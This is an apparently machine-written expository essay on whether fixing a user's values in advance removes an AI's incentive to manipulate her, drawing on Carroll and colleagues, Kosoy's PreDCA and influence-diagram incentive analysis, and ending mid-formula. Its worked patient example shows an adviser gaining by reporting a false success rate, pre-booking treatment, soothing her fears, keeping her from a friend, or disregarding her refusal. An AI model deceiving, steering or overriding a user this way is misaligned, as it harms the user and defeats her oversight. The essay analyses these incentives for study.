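# Steering a User's Actions and Beliefs When the User's Values Are Fixed in Advance

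## What it means to fix a user's values in advance

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve, but those values change, and an AI that talks with someone every day can help change them. One proposed safeguard is to take the user's values as they stood before the AI could influence her, express them as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better), and have the AI maximize that function whatever she later wants. The AI then can't raise its score by changing the function, but the user's actions still affect the outcome and therefore the score. This leaves open whether the AI would gain by deceiving her, steering her actions, or overruling her for her own good, and, if so, which definition of manipulation could be used to detect it.

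Fixing a user's values in advance addresses a problem with the obvious alternative, an AI that maximizes the user's later satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose training rewarded the assistant for how satisfied she ends up, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to good habits. It would then soothe her and support the fast food. Alice would really be satisfied, but because the assistant had changed what satisfies her, and the Alice who made the request might find the result horrifying.

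Another example in the same paper shows the gain in numbers. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one that the AI shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two showings and positive from the third, so its best policy over three or more showings is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues call this sum the real-time objective, because it rates each moment by the values that the person holds at that moment. A final-reward objective, which rates the whole history by the values he ends with, favors converting him even more. Bob's original ratings don't count, so converting him raises the total even if the AI acts only once.

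Under the initial-reward objective, the AI evaluates every later event with the reward function the person had at the start. It maximizes the sum over time of R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where s_t is the situation at time t, a_t is the AI's action and θ₀ is the person's initial state of mind. The real-time objective uses θ_t instead of θ₀. Bob's initial reward function assigns −100 to every showing, so converting him no longer increases the total. Vanessa Kosoy's protocol is a version of this idea in which an AI infers its user's utility function from how the user was before the AI existed.

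The values that the AI keeps in this way are the fixed values, or U0, and what the user wants now are her present values. The safeguard addresses the target-changing incentive, which is an AI's gain from altering the values that determine its own score. Carroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to infer from this that an AI with an initial-reward objective has no reason to influence anyone. It may still have a remaining incentive, which is a gain, measured by the fixed values, from influencing what the user believes, wants or does. The two incentives are easy to confuse when the only examples are people whose tastes change, so a case in which nobody's values change is useful.

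### A patient and a treatment

A patient has to accept or decline a treatment that has a 40% chance of working. Her AI adviser maximizes her values, which are fixed in advance. By those values, accepting is worth +10 if the treatment works and −5 if it fails, and declining is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, the expected value of accepting is 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5, which is positive when p is above one third. At 40% it is +1, so by her fixed values she should accept.

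However, her decision rule (the way she turns beliefs into choices) counts failure as −15 instead of using the fixed value. Her sum is 10p − 15(1 − p), or 25p − 15, so she accepts only if she believes the chance of success is at least 60%. When the adviser honestly reports 40%, she declines. When the adviser reports 70% and she believes it, her sum is +2.5 and she accepts. The true chance is still 40%, so her choice is worth +1 by the fixed values and −5 by her present ones.

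| The adviser's report | Her choice | Worth by the fixed values | Worth by her present values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40%" (true) | declines | 0 | 0 |
| "70%" (false, and she believes it) | accepts | +1 | −5 |

The lie gains a point by the adviser's count but loses five by hers. Her values are the same in both rows, and only her belief about a percentage changed.

The −15 has two possible explanations. She may have changed her mind about how bad a failure would be, perhaps after watching a friend go through one. In that case, −15 is part of her present values, and the last column shows a real loss to her. Or she may care about failure exactly as much as she always has, but fear distorts her decisions. In that case, −15 is an error, and the last column measures that error. Her choices would look the same either way, at least for this treatment, and much of the disagreement about what the adviser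 may do depends on which explanation is correct.

### What an AI can change, and by what means

Carroll and colleagues use a single symbol, θ, for everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. That suits a general theory of influence, but in the patient's case it would hide the difference that matters here, between a false percentage and a new attitude to failure, since both would count as changes in θ. Four things therefore need to be separated.

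The adviser could change her values. If she came to weigh failure at anything milder than about −6.7, such as −6, she would accept at the honest 40% chance of success. It could change her beliefs, by convincing her that the chance is 60% or higher. It could change her options, for instance by leaving "decline" off the form. Or it could leave her values, beliefs and options alone and influence her action directly, by booking the treatment so that she has to cancel it if she does not want it. Defaults strongly influence what people do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the finding that changing the default on organ donor forms greatly raises registrations, because of inertia and the effort of departing from the default.

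These divisions are less clear in real people. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that a person's preferences can be hard to separate from her beliefs, and that an AI may internally represent the world using entirely different categories. A patient's dread of failure, for example, might be a value, a belief about what failure is like, or some of each. The treatment example stipulates an answer that real cases don't provide.

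Steering, used neutrally, means choosing an action because of its effect on what the user does. This includes much ordinary help. For example, a doctor who explains a scan clearly so that her patient will stop smoking is steering him. More loaded words refer to steering in particular ways or for particular purposes.

Persuasion openly offers a person reasons or evidence and lets her decide based on them. Deception causes or maintains a false belief in someone to bring about a result. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice and relies on her being sensible enough to take it. Manipulation, as Todd (2013) roughly characterises it in *Manipulation*, is a way of influencing behaviour distinct from both coercion and rational persuasion. Paternalism overrides or works around a person's present wishes for her own good.

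"Manipulation" is the hard term to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do, but that alone would also fit honest persuasion. A stock case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the concept better. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has run out of reasons to give her and is unwilling to use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, or make her feel guilty for preferring hers. An adviser using the same tactics could report the true 40% and then dwell on how disappointed the patient's children would be. Because manipulation like this need not involve saying anything false, the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues treats deception as a special case of manipulation, one that works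 by inducing a false belief.

Deception also doesn't require a false statement. The same paper observes that you can keep someone off a plane by telling her about recent crashes that really happened. Similarly, the adviser could describe in detail three patients who recovered, leave out the rest, and let its patient arrive at 70% by herself.

The kinds also overlap. If the adviser gives the patient a false "70%" for the patient's own good, that is both deception and paternalism, since deception describes the means and paternalism the purpose. It may also be manipulation, depending on whether the definition requires secrecy, harm, intent or some mixture of them, and philosophers and computer scientists differ over that.

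All these words also presuppose a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI's influence. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline, so a policy influences a person if her reward function develops differently under it than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Her state at the start is a poor baseline because people change unaided, and many of those changes are good. In the treatment example, the natural baseline is the honest report, because the set-up doesn't specify what the patient would have believed without an adviser.

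### Incentives, and how to draw them

The adviser has an incentive to lie in the sense that lying would gain it one point, but it may not actually lie. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list reasons why a system may miss an available gain, including too little data, too little training, limited capacity, and a training process that gets stuck on a merely decent policy. For example, an adviser that has never tried a false percentage may never discover what one would earn. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) states that incentives predict what an agent will do only if it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Because of this assumption, the analysis is more a warning about capable systems than a description of any particular one.

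A language model may also manipulate without any incentive to do so, because it was trained on internet text that contains plenty of manipulative prose and may imitate it. Such an adviser could say "70%" simply because people who promote treatments talk that way, and removing an incentive would not prevent this.

The standard tool for analyzing incentives is the influence diagram, a graph of an AI's decision, the variables that the decision affects, and the utility that the AI maximizes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first has a direct causal effect on the second. A tutorial by the Causal Incentives Working Group (2023) uses a diagram with three nodes: the content that a recommender system picks, the human's preferences, and the reward. One arrow runs from content to preferences and another from preferences to reward, so the recommender can raise its reward by influencing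 the person's preferences.

An AI has a control incentive on a variable when it can influence that variable and thereby raise its utility. The graphical test is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but has no control incentive on it if no move can bring it about.

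The exact definition of a control incentive starts with a policy that is already the best available to the AI. Suppose one variable X responds as if the AI had taken some other action d, while everything else responds to the action it really took. There is a control incentive on X if, for every best policy, some d in some situation that can arise changes expected utility in this way, so that E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an equivalent experiment in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The agent gets two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and another that affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

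The patient's diagram also has three nodes in a row: the adviser's report, her choice, and U0. The adviser's best policy is to report any figure of 60% or more, such as "70%". If her choice alone responded as if the report had been "40%", she would decline, and U0 would fall from +1 to 0. So there is a control incentive on her choice, and also on her belief if we add it as a fourth node between the report and the choice.

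Now suppose the treatment really did work 70% of the time. An honest report of "70%" leads her to accept, which is worth +5.5 by the fixed values, while a report of "40%" would lose all of that value. By the same test, the adviser again has a control incentive on her choice, but here it acts on that incentive by telling the truth. So a control incentive on a person's choice doesn't prove that there is an incentive to deceive her. It shows that her choice is a means to something the AI maximizes, which can be true whether the advice is good or bad.

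The graph alone is even less precise. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses the name "instrumental control incentive", proves its graphical test sound and complete, meaning that the incentive never exists without a path and that, with a path, it exists for at least some choice of numbers. A patient who declines whatever she hears has the same diagram as the one above, yet no report can change her decision. The graph also gives only a yes or a no, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot distinguish a gain of one point from a gain of a thousand.

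Fixing a user's values in advance removes any direct causal arrow from her later values to the system's reward. Carey and colleagues consider a recommender rewarded for the user's clicks, which depend on opinions that its own posts have shaped. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The posts still shape her opinions, but her new opinions no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no control incentive on them. The prediction must not itself include the effect of changed opinions, and one way to ensure this is to train the model on users who have each seen a single post. In the patient's case, fixing the values likewise removes any direct arrow from her present values to the adviser's score. The arrow from her choice to U0 remains. Without it, the adviser would have no incentive to influence whether she took the treatment.

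## The case that fixing the values removes the incentive to manipulate

If the score doesn't depend directly on the user's later values, an AI can't raise its score by changing the standard it is scored against. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, built her protocol for inferring a user's earlier values around this idea. She first called it PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then revised it as Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation.

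Most designs rely on a channel through which the user tells the AI what she wants, such as ratings, typed instructions or a button. An AI that is rewarded for what comes through this channel can get more reward by taking control of it or by manipulating the user. Kosoy's protocol has no such channel. The AI models the user as part of the world and treats her values as a fact about her, which it has to discover like any other fact.

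### Finding the user

The AI starts with many hypotheses about the world and follows the same steps for each. It first works out which programs are running under that hypothesis, because Kosoy treats a person, for this purpose, as a program that turns observations into actions. The mathematics comes from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, where a hypothesis is a joint belief about what the physical world is like and what every program would output. An operation called the bridge transform derives from such a hypothesis which facts about computations the physical world realizes.

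Intuitively, the transform works by a counterfactual test. If the world would look different had a program returned a different output, something in the world is running that program. For example, one program takes a chance of success and returns the patient's "accept" or "decline". If it returned "accept" at 40%, the patient would sign a consent form that otherwise stays blank, so the patient is running the program.

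Next, the AI picks out the programs that are agents, using a measure of how well a program pursues some goal. It then looks for its own precursors, which are the agents that could have prevented it from existing by following a different policy (a complete rule for what to do in every situation). If the patient switched the adviser on, she is a precursor. An electrician who could have cut the power that morning is also a precursor.

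To tell the patient from the electrician, the AI estimates how much its actions, if chosen at random, would reveal about what each agent sees. It also estimates how much each agent's actions would reveal about its own observations. The user is the precursor whose actions and observations are most quickly and closely linked to the AI's. Kosoy imagines an AI that starts up in a room with its user, who reads every character on its screen while a camera records her.

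The precursor test prevents the AI from replacing its user with an agent it built. If closeness were the only criterion, the AI could build an agent that is easy to please, put it in front of the screen and make it the nominal user. This would change the AI's target without changing the original user's values. The test excludes such an agent because an agent that exists only because of what the AI did could not have prevented the AI from existing.

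Another threat comes from hypotheses in which the AI is inside a simulation. Some other intelligence might run the simulation and cause the AI to mistake a different agent for its user. In PreDCA, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. In the later version, it discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

Causal ties also mark when the AI begins to influence the user, and only the user before that point counts. The AI can still use more than the choices she actually made, because her earlier self was a program, and that program determines what she would have done in situations she never met.

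### Inferring what she values

The measure of how well a program G pursues a utility function U is

g(G|U) = −log Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

G* is the policy that the program carries out, and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline mixture. ⌈G⌉ stands for the program's code, which marks the place in the world where a policy takes effect. The code also allows for goals that refer to their owner, such as "my own happiness". U(⌈G⌉, π) is the expected utility if the agent in that place followed π, so Pr[…] is the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, then g is 10 in base-2 logarithms.

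The definition in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a loss function, where lower is better, and counts the random policies whose loss is no greater than the agent's. In terms of utility, it counts the policies that do at least as well as the agent. The inequality is easy to reverse by mistake, which would give an excellent agent a score close to zero, because almost every random policy does worse than it.

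The AI doesn't know U, so it weighs the candidates by

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)]

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The denominator equals 2^(−g), so each candidate's weight is 2^(g − K(U)). A utility function gains weight if the agent serves it unusually well and loses weight if it takes long to describe. The formula penalizes long descriptions because any behavior perfectly fits a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the agent did.

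Suppose that before she had the adviser, the patient faced five treatments with the same stakes but different chances of success: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. She declined the first two and accepted the other three. There are 32 possible combinations of accepting and declining five treatments, and a random policy is equally likely to be any of them.

If failure counts as −5, accepting is worth −3.5, −0.5, +2.5, +5.5 and +8.5 in the five cases, and her answers score higher than any other policy. If failure counts as −15, accepting is worth −12.5, −7.5, −2.5, +2.5 and +7.5. Her answers then total 7.5, and two other policies do at least as well: accepting at 70% and 90%, which totals 10, and accepting only at 90%, which totals 7.5. A third candidate gives her one point for exactly these five answers and nothing for any others. The complexities below are invented for illustration and include five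 extra bits for the third candidate, because it has to list her answers.

| Candidate utility function | Policies at least as good as hers | g | K(U) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure counts as −5 | 1 of 32 | 5 | 10 | 73% |
| Failure counts as −15 | 3 of 32 | 3.4 | 10 | 24% |
| One point for these exact answers | 1 of 32 | 5 | 15 | 2% |

So the adviser would mostly believe in the function that scores −5. But five choices are very little evidence. A function that rates all outcomes alike has a g of zero, but its description is so short that it could outweigh all three. Each further choice that is uniquely best by the −5 function doubles that function's weight relative to indifference. Kosoy also uses g − K(U) to judge whether something is an agent at all, and the patient would fail that test on these five choices, since her score is 5 − 10 = −5. The protocol relies on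 her whole policy, which contains far more than five choices.

The result changes if fear was already distorting her choices before the adviser arrived, because she would then have declined at 50% too. Her answers would be the best possible for −15, while three policies would match or beat them for −5, so the odds would be three to one in favor of −15. The adviser would mistake her fear for a value unless the −5 function were shorter by more than about 1.6 bits or the adviser had evidence besides her choices.

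Kosoy has a partial answer to this. She defines a policy to include both an agent's outward behavior and the computations it runs for itself, which she compares to conscious thoughts. If the patient privately rates failure at −5 and then panics, that rating might count as evidence of her values. Kosoy acknowledges that how this would work for a human brain is speculative. She also suspects that any imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. In the patient's case, an arbitrary choice between −5 and −15 would decide whether she should have the treatment.

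The goal of superimitation, to pursue a person's aims much better than she does, also contains a tension. An observer can infer an agent's utility function almost perfectly only when the agent pursues it almost perfectly, which leaves almost no room for improvement. A less capable agent leaves more room, but errors in the inference may cancel the gain. Kosoy proposes giving the imitator an advantage that the original lacked, such as faster hardware. The patient may choose well given what she can work out in an afternoon, but the adviser can work out more.

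In later work she prefers to measure agency differently, as the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the agent's, minus the length of the description of the agent's goal and prior (its beliefs before any evidence). This is roughly the number of bits in a policy that help make it goal-directed. A contrived goal scores poorly on this measure because describing it takes as long as describing the behavior.

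### Why the AI has no reason to change the target

Kosoy considers what happens if the AI modifies the humans it serves. She sees no problem, because only the humans from before the modification count as precursors. In the later version, she says the AI has no "perverse incentive" to modify the user because it superimitates only the user's past.

A little algebra makes the argument precise. Let ω(a) be the outcome when the AI follows policy a, and let u(a) be the utility function that scores the outcome, which may itself depend on what the AI does. The AI's gain from choosing a over b is

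u(a)[ω(a)] − u(b)[ω(b)] = {u(a)[ω(a)] − u(b)[ω(a)]} + {u(b)[ω(a)] − u(b)[ω(b)]}

The first term in braces is the gain from changing the scoring function while the outcome stays the same, which is the target-changing incentive. The second is the gain from a better outcome, as measured by an unchanged scoring function. If the scoring function depends only on events before the AI could affect anything, then u(a) and u(b) both equal U0, so the first term is zero for every pair of policies.

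Consider an adviser scored by the values the patient holds at the end. If the adviser honestly reports a 40% chance of success, the patient declines and the score is 0. If the adviser instead soothes her until she does not mind failure at all, she accepts, and a 40% chance of +10 gives a score of +4. Accepting is worth −5 by her original values, so the change in her decision contributes −5 to the score, and the adviser's entire gain comes from the +9 contributed by the change in her values.

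That gain also has no limit. If the adviser could also make her rate success at +1,000, its score would be +400. Under the fixed values, soothing her is worth +1 however far it goes, because that is the value of her accepting the treatment. Fixing the values therefore removes an AI's extreme motives to remake a person into someone absurdly easy to satisfy, but the adviser still has an incentive worth +1 to soothe her.

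In the ordinary Bayesian case, the AI has nothing to gain from tampering with its own estimate of U0. It can't change the past, and although it could perhaps lead the patient to say that she cares little about failure and then believe her, an agent that updates correctly can't expect its beliefs to move in a direction it chooses. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 75% chance that she values failure at −5 and a 25% chance that she values it at −15, and that for now she will follow any recommendation. Recommending the treatment is worth 1 in the first case and −5 in the second, so its expected value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−5) = −0.5. Declining is worth 0, so without more information the AI recommends that she decline.

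If it asks her how bad failure would be and gets a true answer, it can recommend the treatment in the 75% of cases where that is right, for an expected gain of 0.75. If it coaches her to answer "−5" whatever the truth is, the answer gives it no information, so its estimate stays at 75% and it gains nothing. An AI of this kind therefore has a reason to let her speak freely about her values, at least while it is unsure of them. This is an advantage over an AI that defines success by her answer, and I think it is the best argument on this side of the debate.

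### Would the user choose to run it?

Kosoy considers an AI aligned, at least approximately, when it maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated using the user's own beliefs. She thinks such an AI deserves trust because users deciding which AI to switch on have only their own values and beliefs to guide them, and those make this AI the rational choice.

An AI that relies on the user's beliefs can still improve on them, because it starts from her beliefs and then collects more evidence. Suppose the patient thinks that her chance of success is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, and knows that the adviser can read a scan that will show which is correct. On her own, she would use the average, 30%, and decline, because accepting at that chance is worth −0.5 by her fixed values. If the adviser secures the right choice in each case, she gets the treatment at 40%, which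 is worth +1, and avoids it at 20%. Before switching the adviser on, she therefore expects +0.5 from it.

Kosoy's criterion scores an AI using the user's initial beliefs and fixed values, so the AI can't raise its score by influencing either one later. If the score depended instead on how well she thinks a treatment went, an adviser could raise it by falsely telling her afterwards that the treatment had worked. However, the criterion ranks AIs by what they can be expected to achieve, and it restricts their methods only as far as her utility function does.

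A common objection is that people have no utility functions because they are inconsistent and often irrational. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already presupposes that people have more or less well-defined values, since otherwise an AI would have nothing to be aligned with. She compares a person's values to the sun's center of mass, a concept astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people turn out to be several agents in one, or to have preferences that shift over time, she would extend the theory when the simple model proved inadequate.

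The reply is effective against the claim that human values don't exist at all. It is less effective in the patient's case, because two well-defined utility functions fit her choices about equally well but lead to opposite recommendations.

### Scoring plans by the current reward function

Tom Everitt and co-authors proposed a related remedy in their work on reward tampering, in which a reinforcement-learning agent gets reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Their agent predicts the consequences of each plan and scores them with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function. A plan to install a more generous function therefore gets no credit for the higher rewards that function would give.

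Suppose that, unlike in Kosoy's protocol, the adviser copies the patient's values afresh each day. On Monday she counts failure as −5, and by Tuesday she will count it as −15. Monday's adviser has nothing to gain from making her easier to please, because it scores every plan using −5 for failure. But if it foresees that Tuesday's adviser will recommend declining, which is one point worse by Monday's values, it has a reason to stop her from changing her mind. An agent that plans as if it will keep using Monday's values has no such reason, though its plans will go wrong when the values change.

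Kosoy's AI takes the patient's values from her past, so a later change of mind can't affect its score, and the AI has no reason to prevent one to protect that score. Her later values may still matter to it because they affect what she does. The drawback is that the score also won't change if she revises her values for good reasons, which is the worry about lock-in.

The reinforcement-learning version is closer to something an engineer could build. It assumes someone has already supplied a reward function, and it needs an agent that plans with a model of the world. It doesn't cover a system that only learns from rewards as they arrive, because a tampered reward would reinforce the tampering.

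### Theorems, conjectures and sketches

The definitions imply that fixing the values removes the target-changing incentive, and Kosoy's more advanced mathematics isn't needed to show this. But the argument assumes that the AI has found the right person and the right cut-off date, and that it maximizes the function it inferred.

The rest is less well established. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves basic properties of the bridge transform for finite sets of programs and physical states. It does not yet give improved regret bounds, which are guarantees on how much an agent loses while it learns. Its rule for when an agent is responsible for an action is tentative and supported by a single result.

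Kosoy has conjectured that an ideal agent's behavior determines its utility function, up to changes of scale that can differ from one region of possible histories to another. Readers found counterexamples in the comments. In one, changing the utility of something that happens only after an action the agent never takes leaves its best policy the same. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated but thinks another version may be true. Inferring values from behavior requires a result of this kind, which would also have to extend to agents as imperfect as people.

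Another conjecture supports the part of the criterion about beliefs. The conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will reach similar conclusions. If so, an AI that watches its user closely should not adopt a hypothesis that the user would reject, such as one in which the AI's real user is a simulator. Kosoy has not proved the conjecture, and she considers it unclear whether humans are physicalist agents.

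The protocol as a whole is informal by her own description, and is not yet even a toy model with unrealistic assumptions. When she introduced PreDCA, she had no concrete plan for the classifier that would distinguish humans from other precursors, because it would take knowledge from outside computer science. The original framework also put a strange constraint on values, under which the AI might ignore a user's wish that certain computations not run. She has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

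She listed "incorrigibility" among her own concerns about PreDCA. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people, it defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. An adviser sure of its −5 would therefore give no extra weight to the patient saying no.

### What Kosoy says about persuasion

Kosoy's argument about modifying the user concerns the user's values, and does not address an AI that leaves those values alone but gives the user a false percentage. When Kosoy's readers discussed PreDCA, they focused mostly on simulated attackers, the definition of a precursor, and whether rogue agents could arise inside the AI's learning process.

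*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* comes closest to this subject when it discusses what a project should promise the rest of the world if it could build an aligned superintelligence on its own. Kosoy is most confident that the project should promise never to make anyone predictably regret having supported it or having failed to oppose it. She also thinks it should promise to use superhuman persuasion only to argue for valid conclusions with valid arguments, and never against the interests of the person it persuades.

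The false "70%" would break that commitment. Accepting the treatment may be right by the patient's fixed values, but the adviser would have persuaded her with a made-up number. However, the commitment is a pledge by the people who run the project, and Kosoy does not derive it from the protocol. One reader asked how the AI should decide what is in a person's interest, and gave the example of a North Korean soldier. The AI could persuade him to defect and risk ending up in a bad job abroad, or to stay loyal and risk raising his children in a poor country. For the protocol's own user, the inferred utility function would presumably determine her interests. But it would not require the AI to use valid arguments unless she already valued being persuaded that way.

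## The case that the incentive moves to the user's actions and beliefs

Kosoy's argument shows that an AI with fixed values gains nothing by changing the function that scores it. But the user's actions also affect the score, and fixing her values doesn't change that. If the best outcome by U0 requires her cooperation and she isn't going to cooperate, the AI gains by changing her mind.

### The full diagram

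So far, the patient's diagram has run from the adviser's report through her choice to U0. A fuller diagram has six nodes: the adviser's decision, the patient's beliefs, her present values, her action, the outcome, and U0. Arrows run from the adviser's decision to her beliefs and her present values, because what the adviser tells her can change either, and from both of those to her action. Her action affects the outcome, which U0 scores.

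Two more arrows start at the adviser's decision. One goes straight to the user's action and represents influence that bypasses her beliefs and values, such as a default booking. The other goes straight to the outcome and represents anything the adviser can do without her. Luck, which the adviser can't change, also affects the outcome, since the treatment may fail.

Fixing the user's values in advance removes only the direct arrow from her present values to the score. Her present values still affect the score through her action and the outcome, and so do her beliefs.

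A graph shows only which incentives are possible, so the size of the gain has to come from the numbers. Let p be the true chance that the treatment works, and q(d) the probability that she accepts after the adviser does d. Accepting is worth 15p − 5 by the fixed values and declining is worth 0, so the adviser's gain from doing d instead of honestly reporting p is

[q(d) − q(honest report)] × (15p − 5)

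The first factor is the change in her behavior, and the second is how much her behavior matters according to U0. When the chance of success is 40%, the second factor is +1 and the honest report leads her to decline, so anything that makes her accept gains one point. The formula has no term for how the adviser got her to accept.

The table shows two ways the adviser can gain. It can change the user's beliefs or circumstances without changing her values. It can also change her present values, which no longer count toward its score but still govern what she does.

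| What the adviser does | What it changes | Her choice | Worth by the fixed values | Worth by the values she then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "40%" | nothing | declines | 0 | 0 |
| Reports "70%" | her belief | accepts | +1 | −5 |
| Books the treatment, and she never gets round to cancelling | her circumstances | accepts | +1 | −5 |
| Reports "40%" and soothes her until failure counts as −6 | her present values | accepts | +1 | +0.4 |

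The last three rows score the same under the fixed values, so the adviser chooses between them on practical grounds such as effort and reliability. If soothing works six times in ten and the false percentage works nine times in ten, soothing has an expected value of 0.6 and lying has 0.9, so the adviser lies.

### When there is nothing to gain

The gain is zero when either factor is zero. The first factor is zero when the adviser cannot change her choice, and the second is zero when her choice makes no difference under U0, which happens at a success rate of exactly one third.

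There is also nothing to gain when she already does what is best under U0. The patient accepts the treatment if its chance of success is 60% or more, and accepting is best under U0 if the chance is above one third, so her choice differs from the best one only between those figures. Within that range, the gain from making her accept rises with the chance of success, from 0.25 at 35% to 2.5 at 50% and nearly 4 just below 60%. At 60% it drops to zero, because an honest report is enough to make her accept. The incentive is therefore strongest just below 60%, where she turns down a treatment that is quite good by her fixed values.

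Even if she and U0 agree on everything now, the adviser can have an incentive to steer her if her values might change. Suppose she still counts failure as −5 and would accept at 40%, but is about to visit a friend whose own treatment failed. After the visit, she would count failure as −15 and decline. The adviser therefore gains a point by keeping her away from the friend.

If the hospital lets the adviser start the treatment itself, the adviser can also get the +1 whatever she believes or chooses. The control incentive on her choice then disappears, because the definition requires that incentive to exist under every best policy, and treating her directly is a best policy that does not need her choice. The adviser no longer has a reason to manipulate her, but only because she has no say in whether she is treated. If she could stop the treatment when she noticed it, her action would matter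 again, and the adviser would gain if she did not notice.

Most systems are somewhere in between, and how easily they can influence people matters. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues expect such incentives to be rare in systems whose outputs barely affect people, since changing anyone would be impossible or not worth the effort. They expect these incentives to be common in systems that can easily influence people, because the reward will usually depend on human actions in some way.

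### A formal model of people who change

The main formal treatment is the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, is a tuple

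⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of the AI's actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in, and each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) describes how both the world and the person's cognitive state change, so an action can change how she will rate later actions.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected sum of R_θ over the whole interaction. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach. Someone then has to choose an objective. One option is the initial-reward objective, which resolves the ambiguity by evaluating policies only with R_θ₀.

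R_θ₀ is close to U0 but not identical to it. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function informally as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if applied to her now, with her current biases and moods. As in Kosoy's protocol, a fear that the patient already had would count as a value, so the adviser would agree with her refusal and have nothing to gain from lying. The adviser gains from the false "70%" only if the fixed function assigns −5 while she acts on −15.

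They also suggest a precaution for models that represent beliefs separately, which is to rate every event as the person would if her beliefs were correct. An AI then can't raise its score by fooling the person who does the rating. The treatment example already includes this precaution, since U0 uses the true 40%, but the lie still raises the score by a point because her false beliefs still affect her choice.

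*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on the DR-MDP, uses a transition rule with separate variables for the person's preferences, her beliefs about the world, and the state of the world. It also distinguishes the AI's action from the "interaction structure", the way designers have set up how information and options are presented. In the patient's case, the adviser chooses what percentage to report, but a designer may have set the consent form to open with "accept" already ticked. Both choices affect what the patient does, but only the adviser's comes from the AI's optimization.

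### Bob from both starting points

Bob, from the first section, rates conspiracy theories at −100 until seeing one converts him, and at +100 while he is converted. In the full example, he also rates each step at which the AI shows him nothing, giving it +10 when unconverted and −100 when converted. Showing him a theory converts him or keeps him converted, and showing him nothing returns him to his original state at the next step.

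The table gives the initial-reward totals over ten steps.

| Bob at the start | The AI always shows theories | The AI never does |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted | −1,000 | +100 |
| Converted | +1,000 | −1,000 |

If Bob starts out unconverted, the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his reward function, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. He would have gone back to normal after one step if the AI had left him alone. If he recovered halfway through, the AI would convert him again because it would still count each showing as +100, even though he would then rate it at −100.

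Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning Bob's reward function may not help, because if the AI has kept him converted, he will again say that he wants conspiracy theories. Their more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

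However, the example is weaker evidence for a remaining incentive than it first appears. Bob has ratings but takes no actions, and the initial-reward total depends only on what the AI shows. Changing his state of mind independently of the theories would not change the total, so by the control-incentive test the AI has no incentive to influence him. It shows him theories because his initial reward function rates them highly, and his staying converted is a side effect.

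The paper still counts this as an incentive because it uses a broader definition. An objective creates incentives for reward influence if every policy that is optimal for it changes how the person's reward function develops, relative to inaction. This deliberately includes side effects, because they can also harm people. For example, suppose an AI is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behavior happens to change people. Its objective would then create an incentive for influence, even though the AI gains nothing from the change. The narrower definition matters more for the present question because it picks out the cases in which the AI benefits from what the person does.

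Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take lock-in to the scale of a population. In their model, every user has an assistant with a record M of her values V, and at each step two rules apply (among others):

M moves by λ(V − M)

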